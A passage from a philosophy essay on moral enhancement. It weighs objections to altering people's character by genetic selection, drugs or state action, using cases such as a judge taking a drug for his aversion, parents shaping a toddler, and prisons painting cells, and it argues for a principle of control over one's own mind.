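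Gheaus's own argument is about how the relationship between parent and child begins. A child doesn't choose to have parents and can't leave them. Parents usually do choose to have a child, but traditionally they have had no more say over what the child would be like than the child has had over them. Gheaus thinks this small equality is valuable because the relationship is otherwise so unequal. Parents who select an embryo for its features, or alter its genes, needlessly destroy some of it.

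Gheaus compares two customs of arranged marriage. In one, only men decide whether to marry, and nobody chooses a spouse. In the other, men can also choose from a few candidates, while women still have no choice. She thinks the first custom is better in one respect, because it treats husband and wife more equally at the start.

Lessons differ from choosing a child's genes because parents give them within a relationship that already exists. A humourless mother who tries to give her son a sense of humour influences what he will be like, but he already exists and can respond to her, if only by groaning at her jokes. Even a baby influences her parents, at first without meaning to, whereas an embryo has no such influence on the people who choose its genes.

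This restriction passes the first test very well, since equality in close relationships matters for reasons unrelated to enhancement. It also has clear implications for new cases, though some are startling. Gheaus thinks it counts against letting adoptive parents choose a child by her features, and to some extent against choosing a partner for looks in the hope that the children will inherit them. In a society where people routinely designed their children, it would even be a reason to shuffle babies among prospective parents. She presents these only as considerations, which others might outweigh.

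But the restriction covers very little of the debate about moral enhancement. Gheaus limits it to features that are medically unnecessary and morally neutral, such as height, musical ability and extroversion. She allows that shaping a child's genes to instil morally required features may be permissible or even mandatory. The argument also concerns choices made before birth, so it doesn't apply to a drug for a boy of six, let alone to James. An objector could try to extend it to parents like those Walker describes, who select embryos for truthfulness or justice, since they too would choose what their child is like before the child could influence them. The objector would then have to show that their choice was unnecessary because a good upbringing would do just as well.

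Gyngell and Browne (2024), in *Shaping children through genetic and environmental means*, reject the argument altogether, denying that it establishes a moral difference between genes and environment. They argue that even if genetic shaping makes the relationship less equal, this is not necessarily bad, and that it is unclear how a child is better off if her parents decline to use the technology.

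This is a serious objection, because a parent who gives up the power to choose does not pass any of it to the child. Gheaus could answer that a relationship can be better without either person being better off, as in her first kind of marriage. But the second custom is offensive largely because men deny women a choice that women could have too. Gheaus says that the analogy is imperfect, and it seems to fail here, because an embryo could not have had a choice for anyone to deny.

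### Governments that change voters

A restriction based on democratic legitimacy targets Persson and Savulescu's hope that morally enhanced citizens would vote for difficult policies, such as serious action on climate change. In a democracy, a government has authority because it carries out the will of its citizens. If it first gives them a drug that makes them want what it plans to do, it is relying on approval that it manufactured, even if the policy is excellent.

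Education is not a good precedent for altering adults' emotions, although defenders usually reply that every state educates its citizens and that education also changes what they want. Parents have a duty to bring up their children, and the state has a duty to help, because children cannot develop without an upbringing. Nobody has a similar duty to bring up adults, who are one another's equals and may refuse lessons. Parents also have to influence toddlers in ways that toddlers don't understand, but this doesn't justify using such methods on people who could understand.

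The restriction has good independent support, and it sorts cases by their effect on political authority rather than by whether they involve a drug. It counts against a history syllabus that a ruling party writes to flatter itself, which seems right, since the pupils will grow up to be voters. It is harder to apply to compulsory lessons against racism, which may also change how pupils vote. Perhaps those lessons are acceptable because pupils can argue with the teacher and later vote for a party that would abolish them.

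The restriction also explains why a state should be slow to treat a racist who does not want treatment. The state may punish him for attacking or cheating people, but he has a right to hold opinions that most people find appalling, and a drug that altered the feelings behind them could interfere with that right. James has no such complaint, because he himself rejects his aversion. Even if his court forced the drug on him, it would wrong only James, since changing one judge's feelings does not change an election.

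### Six cases

The table below applies each of six restrictions separately to six familiar cases. "Acceptable" means only that the method is not objectionable under that restriction. Under cognitive mediation, a method is acceptable only if it works partly through the person's understanding. Under open exchange of reasons, anyone who tries to change another person must let that person reply. We assume that the toddler is 18 months old and that the colour does calm prisoners, unlike Baker-Miller pink. An asterisk marks a verdict that most people would reject.

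| Case | Bodily integrity | Route through the senses | Active participation | Consent | Cognitive mediation | Open exchange of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James takes his drug | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| A court forces the drug on James | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The philanderer avoids the bar | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong* | Acceptable |
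| Parents reward a toddler for sharing | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unclear | Wrong* | Wrong* | Wrong* |
| A prison paints its cells a calming colour | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear |
| Parents argue with a teenager | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong* | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The restrictions based on bodily integrity and the senses have no asterisks, but the table makes them look better than they are. Only its two drug cases enter the body or bypass the senses, so both restrictions are bound to spare the familiar practices. But neither restriction counts against the hidden images on the court's computer screens, because they reach James through his eyes and don't invade his body. The restriction based on the senses also treats James's free choice exactly like the court's compulsion.

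Requiring consent gives an absurd result for the teenager. A boy who shouts that he doesn't want to talk about it has not consented to an argument, but his mother may still tell him that he has hurt his sister. Requiring active participation is hard to apply to the toddler, who does something when she hands over a toy but has no idea that she is taking part in her own moral education.

Requiring cognitive mediation wrongly rules out what the philanderer and the toddler's parents do. Harris's looser version, which requires only a self-conscious plan, would allow what the philanderer does, but it would also allow what James does. Requiring an open exchange of reasons rules out rewarding the toddler, unless it is enough that her parents are ready to explain themselves later. If that is enough, the requirement could also allow parents to give a child a drug.

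The table leaves out Gheaus's restriction and the one based on democracy, because none of the six cases involves an unborn child or an electorate.

### One principle or a patchwork?

An objector may reply that she never meant to rely on only one of these. She could require consent from adults, exempt toddlers and arguments, and treat calming colours as too trivial to matter. This would give the right verdict on all six familiar cases, but with enough exceptions an objection can be made to fit any set of cases, especially one this small. If she adds an exception whenever someone finds a counterexample, nothing can refute her objection, but it also can't guide anyone's decisions.

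Having several restrictions is not suspicious in itself. The law forbids both theft and assault, so a burglar who also hits the owner does two wrongs. Similarly, the court that forces James to take a drug may violate both his right over his body and his right over his mind. Each of these reasons can pass the tests by itself. A single reason is suspicious, however, when it comes with a list of exceptions that it does not explain.

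Many of the restrictions also seem to rest on the same idea, that a person should have control over her own mind. Consent lets her decide whether a change will happen at all. If she can perceive an influence, she has a better chance of avoiding it; if she has to take part, she can stop; and if she is given reasons, she can reject them. Each of these gives her some control, and people often need only one or two of them. For example, the teenager has not consented to the argument, but he can hear it and answer back. James can't argue with a tablet, but he can choose not to take it.

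This would give a reason for exempting toddlers, so the exemption would not be ad hoc. An 18-month-old has very little control over her own mind and will not acquire it without help. Adults may therefore shape her feelings in ways that would be wrong with another adult, as long as they do it for her good or to protect others, and in a way that helps her gain that control later. It also explains why calming paint is a borderline case. Prisoners have little control over the colour of their cells, but if the effect is slight and they know about it and can complain, they keep most of the control they had over their own minds. They would not keep most of it if the colour made them docile for weeks.

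The principle also gives reasonable answers in cases that were not used to derive it. A 15-year-old with a violent temper has a good deal of control over his mind, though less than an adult, so his refusal to take a drug should count heavily, but perhaps not decisively if he is putting his sister in hospital. A woman with advanced dementia is losing control over her mind and will not regain it. Her carers can't prepare her to take over, so they should ask what she would have wanted, and try music before a sedative, because they can switch it off as soon as she frowns. The principle counts against loot boxes if their designers use conditioning to keep players paying after they have decided to stop.

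"Control" is vague, so two people who accept the principle could disagree about how strong a colour has to be before a prison needs permission to use it. The principle also can't explain what is wrong with Antiviral Spray, which does not affect prisoners' minds, without a second principle of bodily integrity. But this kind of vagueness is common in ethics, and the two principles are supported by separate reasons.

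The drawback for Harris is that he cannot use this principle to object to James taking the drug. It counts against forced or secret drugs, and against treatments that destroy a person's ability to change her mind. James knows what he is taking and why, and can stop whenever he likes, so the drug gives him more control over an aversion he has never managed to control by thinking about it. Harris could add that people must not use drugs to control their own feelings, but he would need a reason that did not also apply to an irritable father who drinks coffee before his children wake up.
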